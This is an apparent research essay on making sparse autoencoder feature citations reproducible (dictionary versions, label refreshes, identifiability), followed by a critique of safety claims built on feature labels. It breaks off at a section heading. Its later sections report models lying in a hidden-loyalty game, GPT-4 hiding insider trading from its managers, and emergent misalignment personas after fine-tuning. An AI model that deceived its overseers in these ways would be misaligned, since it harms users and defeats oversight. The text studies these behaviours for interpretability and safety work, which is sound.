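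To reproduce a feature's activity on a token, a reader needs the same activation and the same encoder. The activation depends on the exact revision of the model and the place in the network. "Layer 20" is ambiguous because the residual stream has one value before the layer adds its contribution and another afterwards. The activation also depends on preprocessing, including passage length and whether passages begin with a special marker. Chen's test on GPT-2 small showed that leaving out that marker can change a feature's values almost completely.

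The encoder comes from the dictionary file. Many makers publish their files on Hugging Face, which saves each set of changes as a commit with its own identifier. A path leads to the current version of the file unless it includes a commit identifier, in which case it always leads to the same version. The feature index identifies one entry in that file.

These details are enough for a paper that only reports an experiment on a feature. If the researcher found the feature by searching labels, or quotes its label as evidence, the paper also needs the label's wording, the model and method that produced it, and the date.

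### One feature on Neuronpedia

In the format described in Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the ID for the example above is gemma-2-2b@20-gemmascope-res-16k:454. It has no field for a version, and it omits the sparsity level even though Gemma Scope includes several dictionaries of this size for the same layer.

Neuronpedia's page for the feature fills some of these gaps. The table shows what the page lists in its default view.

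| What a citation must fix | Value for feature 454 | Recorded on the page? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B | Name, but no revision |
| Place in the network | Residual stream after layer 20 | Yes |
| Dictionary file | google/gemma-scope-2b-pt-res/layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71 | Path, but no commit |
| Feature index | 454 | Yes |
| Preprocessing | 36,864 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile | Yes, except for the start marker |
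| Label text | Three different labels | Yes |
| Labelling model and method | GPT-4o-mini with one method, two Gemini models with another | Names, but no dated model versions |
| Label date | – | No |

The path is especially useful because it identifies the version with an average of 71 active features per token. However, the page lists the architecture as JumpReLU and the activation function as ReLU, which could mislead a reader. Someone who rebuilt the encoder from the activation function setting alone would leave out the learned thresholds, and the feature would be active on more tokens.

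Neuronpedia's API also lets other programs request the page's data in machine-readable form. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* describes access to features, explanations and activations, and full exports for some dictionaries, with others available on request. It does not mention model revisions, commits or label dates, so an author should record these separately.

Some Neuronpedia pages contain less information. The page for a feature of Llama Scope's layer 17 dictionary gives the text used for the examples but shows "No Configuration Found" where the dictionary's settings should be. A reader can identify the dictionary from its name, but the page does not point to a file.

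### The late-2025 relabelling

Feature 454 has three labels because Neuronpedia added new ones. In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced a refresh of many Gemma Scope labels. The refresh used a new "General Explainer", a labelling method designed for models that reason before they answer.

The refresh covered five layers of Gemma 2 2B, five of Gemma 2 9B and three of the 9B chat model, at two dictionary sizes each, for a total of 26 dictionaries with about 1.6 million features, or roughly 5 percent of Gemma Scope. The 2B layers range from layer 16 to layer 24 and so exclude layer 12, where researchers have done much of their published work. Neuronpedia also added pages for three layers of the 27B model.

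The refreshed features' pages below, like Neuronpedia's other pages, still show the old labels beside newer ones from a method called np_acts-logits-general. This method is probably the General Explainer, since both the name and the layers match.

| Model, layer and feature | Older label | Newer label or labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 20, 454 | technical terms related to programming and numerical operations | Tokens followed by "max" and its variants; maximum or max |
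| 2B, layer 20, 468 | terms related to scientific and technical processes | followed by a closing parenthesis; words followed by punctuation |
| 2B, layer 16, 11946 | references to data import and export functionalities | File exporting and formats; exporting files and formats |
| 9B chat, layer 20, 125063 | phrases related to manufacturing and its processes | code, math, or coordinate notation |

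These are individual examples, so they can't show how often the labels agree. The labels for feature 11946 agree well. For Neuronpedia's feature 125063, a researcher who searched for "manufacturing" before the refresh and another who searched for "coordinates" after it could have found the same feature and described it in incompatible ways, in papers that cite the same ID.

Even the two newer labels for feature 454 make different claims. According to one, the feature is active on the token before "max". According to the other, it is active on "max" itself. The page's other data favour the first reading but don't settle it. When the feature is active, it most strongly raises the probability that the next token will be "max" or "maximum". The older label is too broad to distinguish between them. If a paper cited feature 454 as "the maximum feature", readers would have to guess which claim was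 meant.

The new method is better documented than the labels it produces. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* links to the code at a fixed commit and states that the labelling model is given 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the 10 next tokens that the feature promotes most, so anyone can look up the instructions. But the labelling model is identified only as "gemini-2.5-flash-lite", and a provider can update the model behind such a name. Another Neuronpedia page shows a label that a user requested from "gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14", a name that identifies a dated version.

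An identifiable label can still be useless. Of the 20 recent labels listed for the new method, one is several thousand characters of the labelling model's reasoning, which stops in the middle of a thought. Another is the single letter "M". The refresh also did not reach every feature. Neuronpedia has no label for feature 24128 in one of the refreshed 9B chat dictionaries.

Keeping old labels lets readers check what an earlier paper quoted, but without dates they can't tell which labels were available when the researcher ran a search. Attribution graphs have the same problem. Neuronpedia's file format allows a saved graph to link to Neuronpedia's feature data instead of including a copy, so the graph can show different labels when someone opens it later. The November update added an option to download a graph together with its labels, which is the better choice for published graphs.

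Dictionaries and labels also reach users at different times. In early 2026, Neuronpedia described the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries as final while it was still uploading their feature pages and labels. A single release date for Gemma Scope 2 therefore can't show which labels existed when someone used it.

### Changes in the software

SAELens users load a dictionary by giving two names, neither of which includes a commit. The library looks the names up in a list of Hugging Face repositories and paths, and the template that Neuronpedia's instructions give for new entries has no field for a commit either. If someone replaces a file or edits the list, the same two names can load something different.

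The list has contained mistakes. The notes for SAELens 3.14.0 include a fix to the Gemma 2 paths, and a later change corrected the width given for one set of Llama Scope dictionaries. A wrong path may just cause an obvious error, but a path to the wrong existing file would do more harm because the code would run and return plausible numbers.

Version 6 of the library, released on July 14, 2025 according to the package listing piwheels' *sae-lens*, made larger changes. In earlier versions, the loading function returned the SAE, its settings and a record of how often each feature was active. According to the SAELens migration guide, it now returns only the SAE, although the old form should still work with a warning. The sample code that McDougall and colleagues published with Gemma Scope 2 five months later still uses the old form.

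The effect on training is more serious. The new version removed several training options and changed some defaults. For JumpReLU SAEs, the default starting threshold is now ten times as high, and the default bandwidth, which controls how the thresholds adjust during training, is 50 times as large. An old training script that relied on the defaults may therefore produce a different dictionary, even with the same data and random seed. A paper that gives only "trained with SAELens" omits details needed to reproduce its dictionary.

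Some later fixes affected people who only used existing dictionaries. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) lists a September 26 correction to how the library converts old TopK dictionaries when loading them. The notes don't specify how far off the results had been. In October, the developers fixed a case where a request to add the start marker did not work, and corrected example notebooks that looked for the marker setting in the wrong place. Because the marker matters so much, a study run before these fixes could differ from a careful repeat run after them, even if both used the same dictionary file.

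Documentation can also be wrong about which model a dictionary was trained on. The Gemma Scope 2 page for the 4B chat model's dictionaries describes one folder as containing SAEs trained on the 270M base model, apparently because someone copied the text from another page. A user would soon notice this error, because the two models' activations have different lengths. A mix-up between the base and chat versions of one model would be harder to catch, because their activations have the same length.

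Scores also depend on software versions. Neuronpedia's scoring software did not specify which revision of a supporting library it used, so Chen had to infer the version behind the stored scores. The inference is reasonable because the way the relevant code marks tokens did not change after November 2024, and the scores date from 2025. When Chen recalculated the scores from the stored answers, 112 of the 1,001 results differed from those on the site, although the averages were close.

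Chen could be much more precise about delphi, where every change has a commit, and traced the reversal of its centring setting to commit cc9387c. If a methods section quotes the setting without a commit, readers therefore can't tell which kind of passage the researchers used.

Chen's own materials are to include the size of every input file and its SHA-256 hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if even one character does. Chen replaces Neuronpedia's passages with hashes because the licence for the data is unclear, and readers can fetch the passages again from the site. Comparing the hashes would reveal any revision but could not restore the earlier text, so anyone who needs to rerun the analysis will also need a saved copy.

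### Why a new dictionary can't simply replace the old one

When a maker releases a better dictionary for the same model, a table showing, for example, that old feature 454 is now feature 9021 would be convenient. Such a table is difficult to make because changing only the random seed often changes more than half of the features, as Barez and colleagues report.

Missing counterparts cause particular trouble for papers that cite several features together. If each feature in a ten-feature circuit has an independent 50 percent chance of having a counterpart in the new dictionary, the chance that all ten do is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. At 80 percent per feature, it is 11 percent, and at 95 percent it is 60 percent. These figures are only a guide because real matches probably cluster, but a table that correctly maps most single features to the new dictionary can still fail for most circuits.

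Even a perfect training method would not necessarily produce one correct list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues used a second SAE to decompose the feature directions of a first. It split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Neither description is wrong, and a dictionary can contain the whole, the parts or some of both. One feature in the old dictionary may therefore correspond to three in the new one.

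Neuronpedia's circuit tracer lets users switch between Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders and another group's cross-layer transcoders for the same prompt to Gemma 2 2B. Switching changes which features appear in the graph.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give a precise account of what a stable dictionary would require. They compare two SAEs trained independently on the same kind of data. Let f and f′ be the strengths that their encoders give to an activation x, and let D and D′ be their dictionaries. The SAEs are nearly identifiable if some rearrangement Π makes both of these differences small:

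‖f(x) − Π f′(x)‖ ≤ ε₁ for almost every x

‖D − D′ Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂

Π can renumber the features and reverse their signs, because neither the order nor the sign matters. A citation would need Π as a conversion table between versions. The first condition requires matching features to be active to a similar degree on the same inputs, and the second requires them to have similar directions.

The first condition does not follow from the second, as a small invented case shows. Let two SAEs share a dictionary that includes these four directions:

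- U = (1, 0)
- V = (0, 1)
- W = (0.6, 0.8)
- Z = (0.8, 0.6)

For the activation (1.4, 1.4), one encoder might return a strength of 1.4 for both U and V, while another might return a strength of 1 for both W and Z. Both rebuild the activation exactly with two features. A paper based on the first encoder would correctly report that U and V were active on this token, but someone using the second would find neither. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any sufficiently accurate, continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative with different active features. They don't prove that this is true of every public dictionary.

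They also found a condition that prevents it. For the combinations of features that actually occur, the squared length of a reconstruction must be close to the sum of its squared feature strengths. With U and V, both numbers are 3.92. With W and Z, the squared length is still 3.92 but the sum is only 2, because W and Z point in nearly the same direction. If a dictionary avoids such overlaps among features that occur together, and the text contains enough different combinations, rival encodings are largely ruled out.

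This distinction helps explain an apparent disagreement about how unstable SAEs are. In Nelson and colleagues' summary, Song and colleagues (2025) compared feature directions and argued that TopK SAEs are fairly stable when retrained. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that even SAEs with the same dictionary can give very different feature strengths for the same data. Both can be right, and which result matters depends on the claim the citation supports. A claim about the effect of adding a feature's direction to the model needs a stable direction, while a claim about which texts activate the feature also needs a stable encoder.

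Nelson and colleagues propose the identifiable SAE, which improves on standard TopK SAEs in both stability and reconstruction error. One of its changes lets features have negative strengths. Ordinary SAEs often contain two features that point in opposite directions, and a single feature that can be positive or negative can replace both. Labels would then have to describe each sign separately.

If such designs become common, conversion between training runs could become practical. But the guarantee covers only dictionaries of the same design trained on the same data distribution, and new releases usually also change the training text, dictionary size or sparsity. It also doesn't apply to the dictionaries that researchers have already cited.

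### Versions and coordinates in biology

GenBank gives each sequence an accession number that stays the same and a version number that goes up when the sequence changes. In U12345.1, the accession number is U12345 and the version number is 1. If the submitters correct even one letter of the sequence, the new version becomes U12345.2. The old version remains available, so a paper that cites U12345.1 still refers to the original sequence.

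UniProt, the protein database that includes Swiss-Prot, gives each entry two version numbers, one for its sequence and one for the whole entry, including annotations. Correcting a description changes the entry's version number but not the sequence's. UniProt also keeps earlier versions of each entry. A feature database could do the same, with one version number for the dictionary and another for the labels.

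Biologists can also convert old citations of positions in the human genome. Many melanomas have a mutation that changes one letter in the BRAF gene, on chromosome 7. That letter is at position 140,453,136 in GRCh37, an older version of the human reference genome, and at 140,753,336 in its successor, GRCh38. The chromosome's sequence identifier also changed, from NC_000007.13 to NC_000007.14.

Conversion software uses an alignment that divides the two versions into matching blocks. Every position within a block moves by the same amount, so the software finds the block that contains BRAF and adds 300,200 to the gene's position. This works for most of the genome, but it can fail where the new version has removed, split or duplicated a stretch of sequence. The software then returns no position or several.

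Feature splitting resembles these failures, but in a dictionary the difficulty extends beyond a few awkward regions. Both versions of the genome are meant to record the same chromosomes, and the letters around BRAF are nearly the same in each. Two dictionaries of the same activations can divide them up differently and still be about equally accurate. Correcting the genome also brings it closer to something biologists can check independently, whereas no such standard exists for deciding whether Einstein should be one feature or three.

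### When the sequence is fixed but the annotation changes

Changes in annotation can alter published results even when the genes and the experiment stay the same. Biologists often finish an experiment with a list of unusually active genes. To interpret it, they use enrichment analysis, which tests whether the list contains more genes from a particular biological process than chance would explain. The result depends on which genes the annotation database assigns to that process.

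In a made-up example, an experiment picks out 100 of 20,000 genes. An old database assigns 10 genes to wound healing, and one of them is on the list. A random list of 100 genes would include at least one of those 10 about 1 time in 20, so the match is weak evidence when the software tests thousands of processes. A newer database assigns 40 genes to wound healing, and five of them are on the list. The chance of at least five matches in a random list is about 1 in 600,000, so the same experiment is now strong evidence that wound healing is involved.

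Wadi and colleagues (2016) found that most of the papers they surveyed cited enrichment software with outdated annotations. With those annotations, the software identified only a minority of the processes it identified with current ones. Tomczak and colleagues (2018) applied early and recent versions of the Gene Ontology, a standard set of terms for gene functions, to the same lists of genes from studies of disease, and the results had little in common. Both findings show that "we used the Gene Ontology" is too vague for a methods section, though they don't imply that every newer annotation is right.

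Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on feature labels, although the 2025 refresh makes it possible. A researcher could repeat published analyses that searched or counted labels in one of the refreshed dictionaries, using both the older and newer labels, and see how many conclusions change. This would isolate the effect of the labels, since the dictionaries stayed the same.

### What interpretability researchers can copy

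The same record-keeping applies directly to interpretability artifacts. Database maintainers can add version numbers to dictionaries and labels, date every label, and keep old versions available. Authors can cite commits, the exact version of the labelling model, and the date of a search. These practices work even if two dictionaries disagree, because each record refers to a fixed file.

Conversion and carrying labels forward to a new dictionary both need a stable underlying object. Li and colleagues' attempt to copy labels between features with similar directions shows how unreliable carrying labels forward can be. If a maker publishes a table linking old features to new ones, the table should give a measure of similarity for each pair, based on both the features' directions and when they are active, and allow for features with several counterparts or none.

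If the model itself does not change, an author can avoid conversion by publishing the cited feature's parameters. In a JumpReLU dictionary such as Gemma Scope, a feature's activity depends only on its own encoder direction, offset and threshold. For Gemma 2 2B, these and the decoder direction come to 4,610 numbers, or about 18 kilobytes. A reader could then compute the feature's activity without finding the original dictionary. This is less convenient for TopK dictionaries, because the reader also needs all the other features for comparison.

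Those numbers would be of no use with a different model. To let readers look for the feature there, an author can publish the test that identified it. A paper about feature 454 might include 100 sentences in which "max" is the next word and 100 similar ones in which it isn't. Someone with a new dictionary, or a dictionary for another model, could run the sentences and see whether one feature separates the two sets, several together do, or none does.

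## What happens when a safety claim rests on a public label?

Safety researchers want to know when a model is lying, and the labels in a public dictionary seem to offer a shortcut. A researcher can search them for "deception", run a suspicious conversation through the model, and check whether any of the matching features are active. This check doesn't establish whether the model was deceiving someone, but a researcher could easily take an active feature as proof of deception, or the absence of one as proof of honesty.

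### The steps between a label and a claim

Claims like these depend on up to four assumptions, and each needs its own evidence:

- The label is right. The feature has to respond to deception, and not to something that often appears beside it, such as accusations or courtroom language. Many labels in the hand check described earlier failed at this step.
- The feature covers the concept. A "deception" label usually comes from texts about deception, such as a novel in which a character lies. A model that is lying writes text that looks sincere, and a feature for the first may not respond to the second.
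- The feature works in the new setting. One that tracks false claims in news reports may be silent during a game or a business negotiation.
- The feature has a causal role. This matters if the claim is that the feature makes the model lie, or that suppressing it would stop the lying. A feature used only as an alarm doesn't need a causal role.

A feature that detects deception fairly well can still give mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose a feature is active in 80 percent of deceptive answers and 5 percent of honest ones. In a test where half the answers are deceptive, 94 percent of the answers it flags are deceptive. In ordinary use, perhaps 100 answers in 10,000 are deceptive. The feature then flags 80 of those and 495 honest ones, so only 14 percent of the answers it flags are deceptive.

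### Lying to win a game

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features with deception labels are active when a model lies. They adapted Secret Hitler, a game about hidden loyalties. Each model received an invented transcript of an unfinished game in which it was the secret leader of the minority party and one vote away from winning. Two other players demanded to know its party. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them, and the prompt told the model to play ruthlessly. All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had only 2 to 30 trials, so the lying rates for individual models are rough.

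For Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues searched Gemma Scope's labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four of the features they found, including "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech", were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, about secrecy, was reliably active. The features were also mostly inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading from its managers. Gemma was only reading GPT-4's lies in this second test, so the result shows whether the features recognise a lie, but not whether they are active when Gemma tells one.

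The team then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a version of the game that used snails and slugs to avoid politics. They picked more than 100 features by hand from Goodfire's dictionary and set them to −1 (strongest suppression) or +1 (strongest amplification). The model still claimed to be a snail, and it lied at both extremes of a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The tool itself seemed to work, since suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

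An appendix describes three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but the text became barely coherent. Maximising the feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it had answered honestly. Maximising the one labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies, though searching the labels for "honesty" would not have turned up this feature.

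These results are good evidence that searching for "deception" doesn't produce a working lie detector, but weaker evidence about why. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how often the same features were active when a model told the truth in the game. They also give feature numbers and a dictionary size for Gemma Scope but no layer, so readers can't be sure which features they tested.

A better comparison would give the model the role of an ordinary snail in half the trials. "I am a snail" would then be true in one half and false in the other, with the wording unchanged. Researchers could rank every feature, regardless of its label, by how much its activity differs between the two halves, and test the best ones on new games. If a feature with an unrelated label separates lies from truths, the labels were at fault. If only a simple classifier on the raw activations separates them, the dictionary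 is missing something. If neither works, the model may not represent the lie at that layer.

The last possibility looks unlikely for Llama 3.3 70B. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover subtracted the model's average activation on honest answers from its average on deceptive ones. The resulting direction separated the two with an AUROC of 0.92, meaning a random deceptive answer scored higher than a random honest one 92 percent of the time. Glover used other scenarios, so the direction might do worse in the snail game.

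DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried an approach without labels, on 149 prompts that invited Llama to trade on inside information. The features' overall activity separated responses that made the trade from refusals. But making an illegal trade is different from lying about it. The most distinctive features also had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", so these features may only have reflected differences in how trade orders and refusals are written.

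Researchers can also choose features by their effects, which avoids relying on labels. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model holds a secret key. The researchers raised or lowered each feature by five times its original strength, and kept the 112 features that switched a response between revealing the key and withholding it. They also compared the ten most frequent of these with 100 groups of ten random features. But the test counts any response that fails to reveal the key as deceptive, so a feature that merely garbles the text could qualify.

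### Claims of conscious experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used the same Goodfire dictionary to study a more contentious question. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own act of focusing and keep feeding its output back into its input. Then they asked it, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?", and told it to answer honestly. As it answered, they suppressed or amplified features labeled as related to deception and roleplay.

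They first tested six features one at a time, at strengths from −0.6 to +0.6, with ten runs at each setting. Suppressing any of the six made the model say yes nearly every time, and amplifying any of them made it rarely say yes. In the main experiment, they changed two to four of the features together. The model said it was conscious in 48 of 50 trials with suppression and 8 of 50 with amplification, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

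Berg and colleagues argue that if the model's claims of experience were an act, amplifying roleplay and deception should have produced more of them. They write that the result, taken at face value, implies that the model may be roleplaying when it denies having experience, but they do not conclude that it is conscious. Live Science's *Switching off AI's ability to lie makes it more likely to claim it's conscious* presents a handful of labelled features as a general ability to lie that researchers could turn off.

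That reading holds only if the labels describe what the features do to the output, and some of the results suggest they don't. One of the six labels is about maintaining a roleplay by concealing the model's artificial nature. Amplifying a feature that did this should make the model claim to be more like a person, but it made the model insist that it was a machine. Some of the answers under amplification are also about pretence, such as "My words are a fabrication of awareness." A simpler explanation is that amplifying the features makes the model write about fakery, and a model writing about fakery when asked about its consciousness will tend to call that consciousness fake.

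*The Secret Agenda* is also hard to reconcile with the idea that suppression made the model honest. One of Berg and colleagues' six features is labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", so it is probably the same feature that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested. Suppressing it at −0.6 was enough to make the model say it was conscious, yet in *The Secret Agenda* the model still lied about being a snail at −1.

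In one of several checks of their own, Berg and colleagues steered the same features while Llama answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Llama answered truthfully 44 percent of the time with the features suppressed and 20 percent with them amplified. They take this as a sign that the features track honesty in general. But they give no score for the unsteered model. If that score was also about 44 percent, suppression didn't improve truthfulness and amplification reduced it. TruthfulQA scores also don't distinguish lies from mistakes.

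A second check tested whether suppressing the features weakened the model's safety training in general. If it had, suppression should also have produced more violent or toxic text, and it did not. Amplifying the features, however, raised the average toxicity rating from 1.00 to 2.05 on a five-point scale. The sample is small, with 20 trials per condition, but the increase is another hint that these features affect more than honesty.

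The third check used other opening prompts, such as writing a history of Rome. The model never claimed experience after these prompts, in 20 trials with suppression and 20 with amplification. This could mean that the effect is specific to self-reference, but a general push towards "yes" could also produce the same pattern. Suppose suppression multiplies the odds of a yes by 20 and amplification divides them by 20. If the odds after the self-reference prompt start out even, the model answers yes 95 percent of the time with suppression and 5 percent with amplification. If the odds after the Roman history prompt start at 1 to 3,000, suppression raises them only to 1 to 150, and 20 trials will probably produce no yes.

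Steering can make a model agree with nonsense. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tests this by asking whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The model always said no without steering, but said yes in up to 12 to 16 percent of cases with it. That effect is much smaller than the 80-point gap here, so such agreement probably isn't the whole explanation, though Berg and colleagues' features could have a stronger effect.

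*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) considers a possibility that Berg and colleagues list among their study's limitations. The model may have learned to describe experience from human writing, without representing the description as pretense. Deception features would then play no part in its claims of experience. This explains how the claims could persist when those features are suppressed, but not why they nearly disappear when the features are amplified.

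Four additions would do much to rule out a labelling artifact. The most important is a comparison with random features steered just as strongly, which Berg and colleagues don't describe. They could also report the unsteered rate beside every pair of results, and reverse the question by asking whether the model lacks experience. If suppression raises the rate of "yes" to both versions, it is changing how readily the model agrees. Finally, they could check whether the six features are active when the model tells a known lie. Some of the same researchers have since used stricter controls on the same model in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), including random features and prompts held back from feature selection. They found that in 3.8 percent of cases, Llama 3.3 70B explicitly corrected itself in its output after steering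 had pulled it off topic. Steering can therefore fail for reasons other than a faulty feature, though resistance this rare could hardly explain the lies in the snail game.

### Outsiders test a laboratory's finding

Public artifacts can also make a safety claim easier to check. In 2025 OpenAI used a private SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For instance, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* traces this to a few "misaligned persona" features, mainly one for a toxic persona. Outsiders couldn't examine that feature because they had neither GPT-4o's weights nor the SAE.

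Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen tested the general idea on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, which made it misbehave on questions unrelated to medicine. They also trained new dictionaries of 131,072 features. At each layer, they subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's and kept the 200 features whose directions were closest to the difference.

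Claude labelled the features only after that, describing each one and rating how relevant it seemed to misalignment. Arditi and Chen read the top examples themselves and measured how much steering each feature changed the model's choices on 32 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. They picked ten features per model, including ones for evil personas, psychological manipulation and fictional villains. When they removed the ten features from a single layer, the fine-tuned models misbehaved much less often and stayed coherent. Some misbehaviour remained, so the ten features are only part of the explanation.

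The features aren't all about evil. One Llama feature is active on requests for opposites, and another on requests for nonsense. When Arditi and Chen steered with the nonsense feature and asked how to make quick money, the model recommended folding a paper clip 17 times. Fine-tuning on good medical advice also strengthened many of the misalignment features, though less than bad advice did. Part of the effect may come from fine-tuning in general, which could weaken whatever normally suppresses these features. Arditi and Chen also don't describe removing ten random features for comparison, which would have shown how much of the improvement was specific to these ten.

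Their results support OpenAI's general claim but don't confirm anything about the particular feature in GPT-4o. The results also depended on making new dictionaries. Arditi and Chen found far fewer misalignment features with SAEs trained on ordinary documents than with SAEs trained on chat, so someone relying on an existing base-model dictionary might have reported a failure to replicate. The new dictionaries are public, and Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* page lists them as a September 2025 release. Anyone can look up the evil persona feature there (number 87027 at layer 11) and steer with it.

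In later work, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) added a control with random directions. They took a persona direction from one Qwen 2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions, so the persona direction accounts for roughly 1.7 percentage points.

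### Features that predict wrong answers

An October 2026 audit shows how many promising features fail this kind of checking. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) looked for features associated with wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. The study used two small Gemma 3 models, Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries and eight sets of questions, and varied the prompt wording and option order. Classifiers using the features at the end of the prompt separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715.

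A feature can predict errors for uninteresting reasons, such as responding to the letter of the correct option, the prompt's wording, the order of the options, or a topic the model happens to be bad at. Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured how much each feature depended on each of these four, ranked the features from 0 to 1 on each measure, and used a feature's highest rank as its artifact score. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed filters that included a maximum artifact score of 0.80. They kept the best 300, and then the 55 of those whose directions were most relevant to the choice between the right answer and the most likely wrong one.

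Of those 55 features, 26 (47 percent) still carried a warning tag. A feature could get a tag for an artifact score of at least 0.70, for being active on too much text, or for a description that suggested a topic or a formatting pattern. The artifact score is the highest of four ranks, so about 76 percent of features would reach 0.70 even if all four measures were independent noise. The third criterion depends on the descriptions, so a bad description could add a tag or hide the need for one. The 47 percent is therefore not an error rate, but almost half the features on a heavily filtered list still needed another look before anyone could call them error features.

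The team then changed the 55 features one at a time. Changes at the question or the answer options corrected 0.19 percent of wrong answers, compared with 0.06 percent for random features, a real but tiny difference. The 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations of a feature and a prompt, and the same changes turned 36 right answers wrong. At the last token of the prompt, random features moved the model's preferences more than the selected ones did.

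Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting hallucinations. Its features predicted errors well and had by far the largest effect on the model's preferences. But 95.5 percent of them exceeded the artifact limit every time the method selected them, and they did not correct detectably more answers than random features. Features that track the format of a test can both predict errors well and strongly affect the output.

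Steering results have a similar weakness as evidence about what a feature represents. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, made steering directions for 950 concepts and broke each one down into Gemma Scope features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time. A direction can therefore change a model's behaviour as expected without matching the feature labelled with the intended concept.

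### When the dictionary is private

Critics of Berg and colleagues can rerun the experiment because the model and the dictionary are public. Frontier laboratories, however, often study their own models with dictionaries that nobody else has. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI looks for the features behind particular bad responses. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a search for features that fine-tuning on bad advice had weakened, to see whether strengthening them would restore good behaviour. It numbers the features by how much their activity changed, so "#-1" is the one that fell most, but only someone who has the dictionary and can repeat the ranking can tell which feature that is.

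| What an outsider wants to know | Public dictionary, open model | Private dictionary, closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label fit the feature? | Can test it on any text | Can read the examples the laboratory publishes |
| Did the search miss a better feature? | Can rank all the features | Can't check |
| Is the feature active in a new setting? | Can run new prompts | Has to ask the laboratory |
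| Would random features do the same? | Can steer with them | Depends on what the laboratory reports |
| Does the general finding hold elsewhere? | Can test other open models | Can test open models |

The last row is less helpful than it looks. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a failed attempt to repeat an Anthropic finding that Claude can sometimes detect changes to its own activations. The ability might belong to all large models with similar training, only to models trained Anthropic's way, or only to the most advanced versions of Claude. The failure on Llama counts against the first possibility but not the other two. A safety assessment usually concerns one model, and an experiment on a different model can't refute a claim of that kind.

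Private dictionaries do have advantages. A laboratory can train them on the model it is about to release, using the conversations that concern it most, while public dictionaries mostly describe smaller and older models. Publishing a dictionary also carries some risk, since people can use the same feature to suppress a misaligned persona or to strengthen it. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the dangers of interpretability research.

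Laboratories can allow some checking without releasing anything. Anthropic has published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues on its findings. One contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, repeated some of the work on an open model. A laboratory could go further and run prompts written by outsiders, then report how active a named feature is on each one. This would test whether the feature works in new settings, though outsiders would still have to trust that the laboratory had reported every result.

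### Minimum checks

The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| The feature was active, so the model was lying | Compare true and false statements with the same wording in the same setting, and estimate how common lies are in actual use |
| No deception feature was active, so the model was honest | Show that the features are active on known lies in that setting, and that a classifier on the raw activations finds nothing they miss |
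| The feature makes the model lie | Report the unsteered rate, steer random features equally hard, reverse the question, and check that the text stays coherent |
| A laboratory's finding holds in other models | Choose features by a stated rule, and repeat the test with harmless fine-tuning and random features |

For all of these, researchers should choose the features on one set of prompts, test them on another, and report how many features they tried. The random features also need to resemble the chosen ones. HalluSAE's features were typically active on 58 percent of prompts and the random ones on about 0.1 percent, which makes any difference between the two groups hard to interpret.

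A feature that is inactive in all of 30 known lies could still be active in up to about 10 percent of such lies, so a claim that it never responds to them needs more trials. Random controls also require many trials. If a chosen set of features were no better than random, it would have about a 1 in 100 chance of having a larger effect than all of 100 random sets. Testing 100 random sets in Berg and colleagues' main experiment, with 50 trials in each direction, would take 10,000 short conversations with an open model.

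## Who corrects a shared resource, and by what rules?

A researcher who runs checks like these will eventually find a public label that is wrong. Whether anyone fixes it depends on who is allowed to change the record and whose job it is to do so. Biologists have assigned these roles in several ways, and what happens to a known error depends on the arrangement.

### Archives, curated databases and community databases

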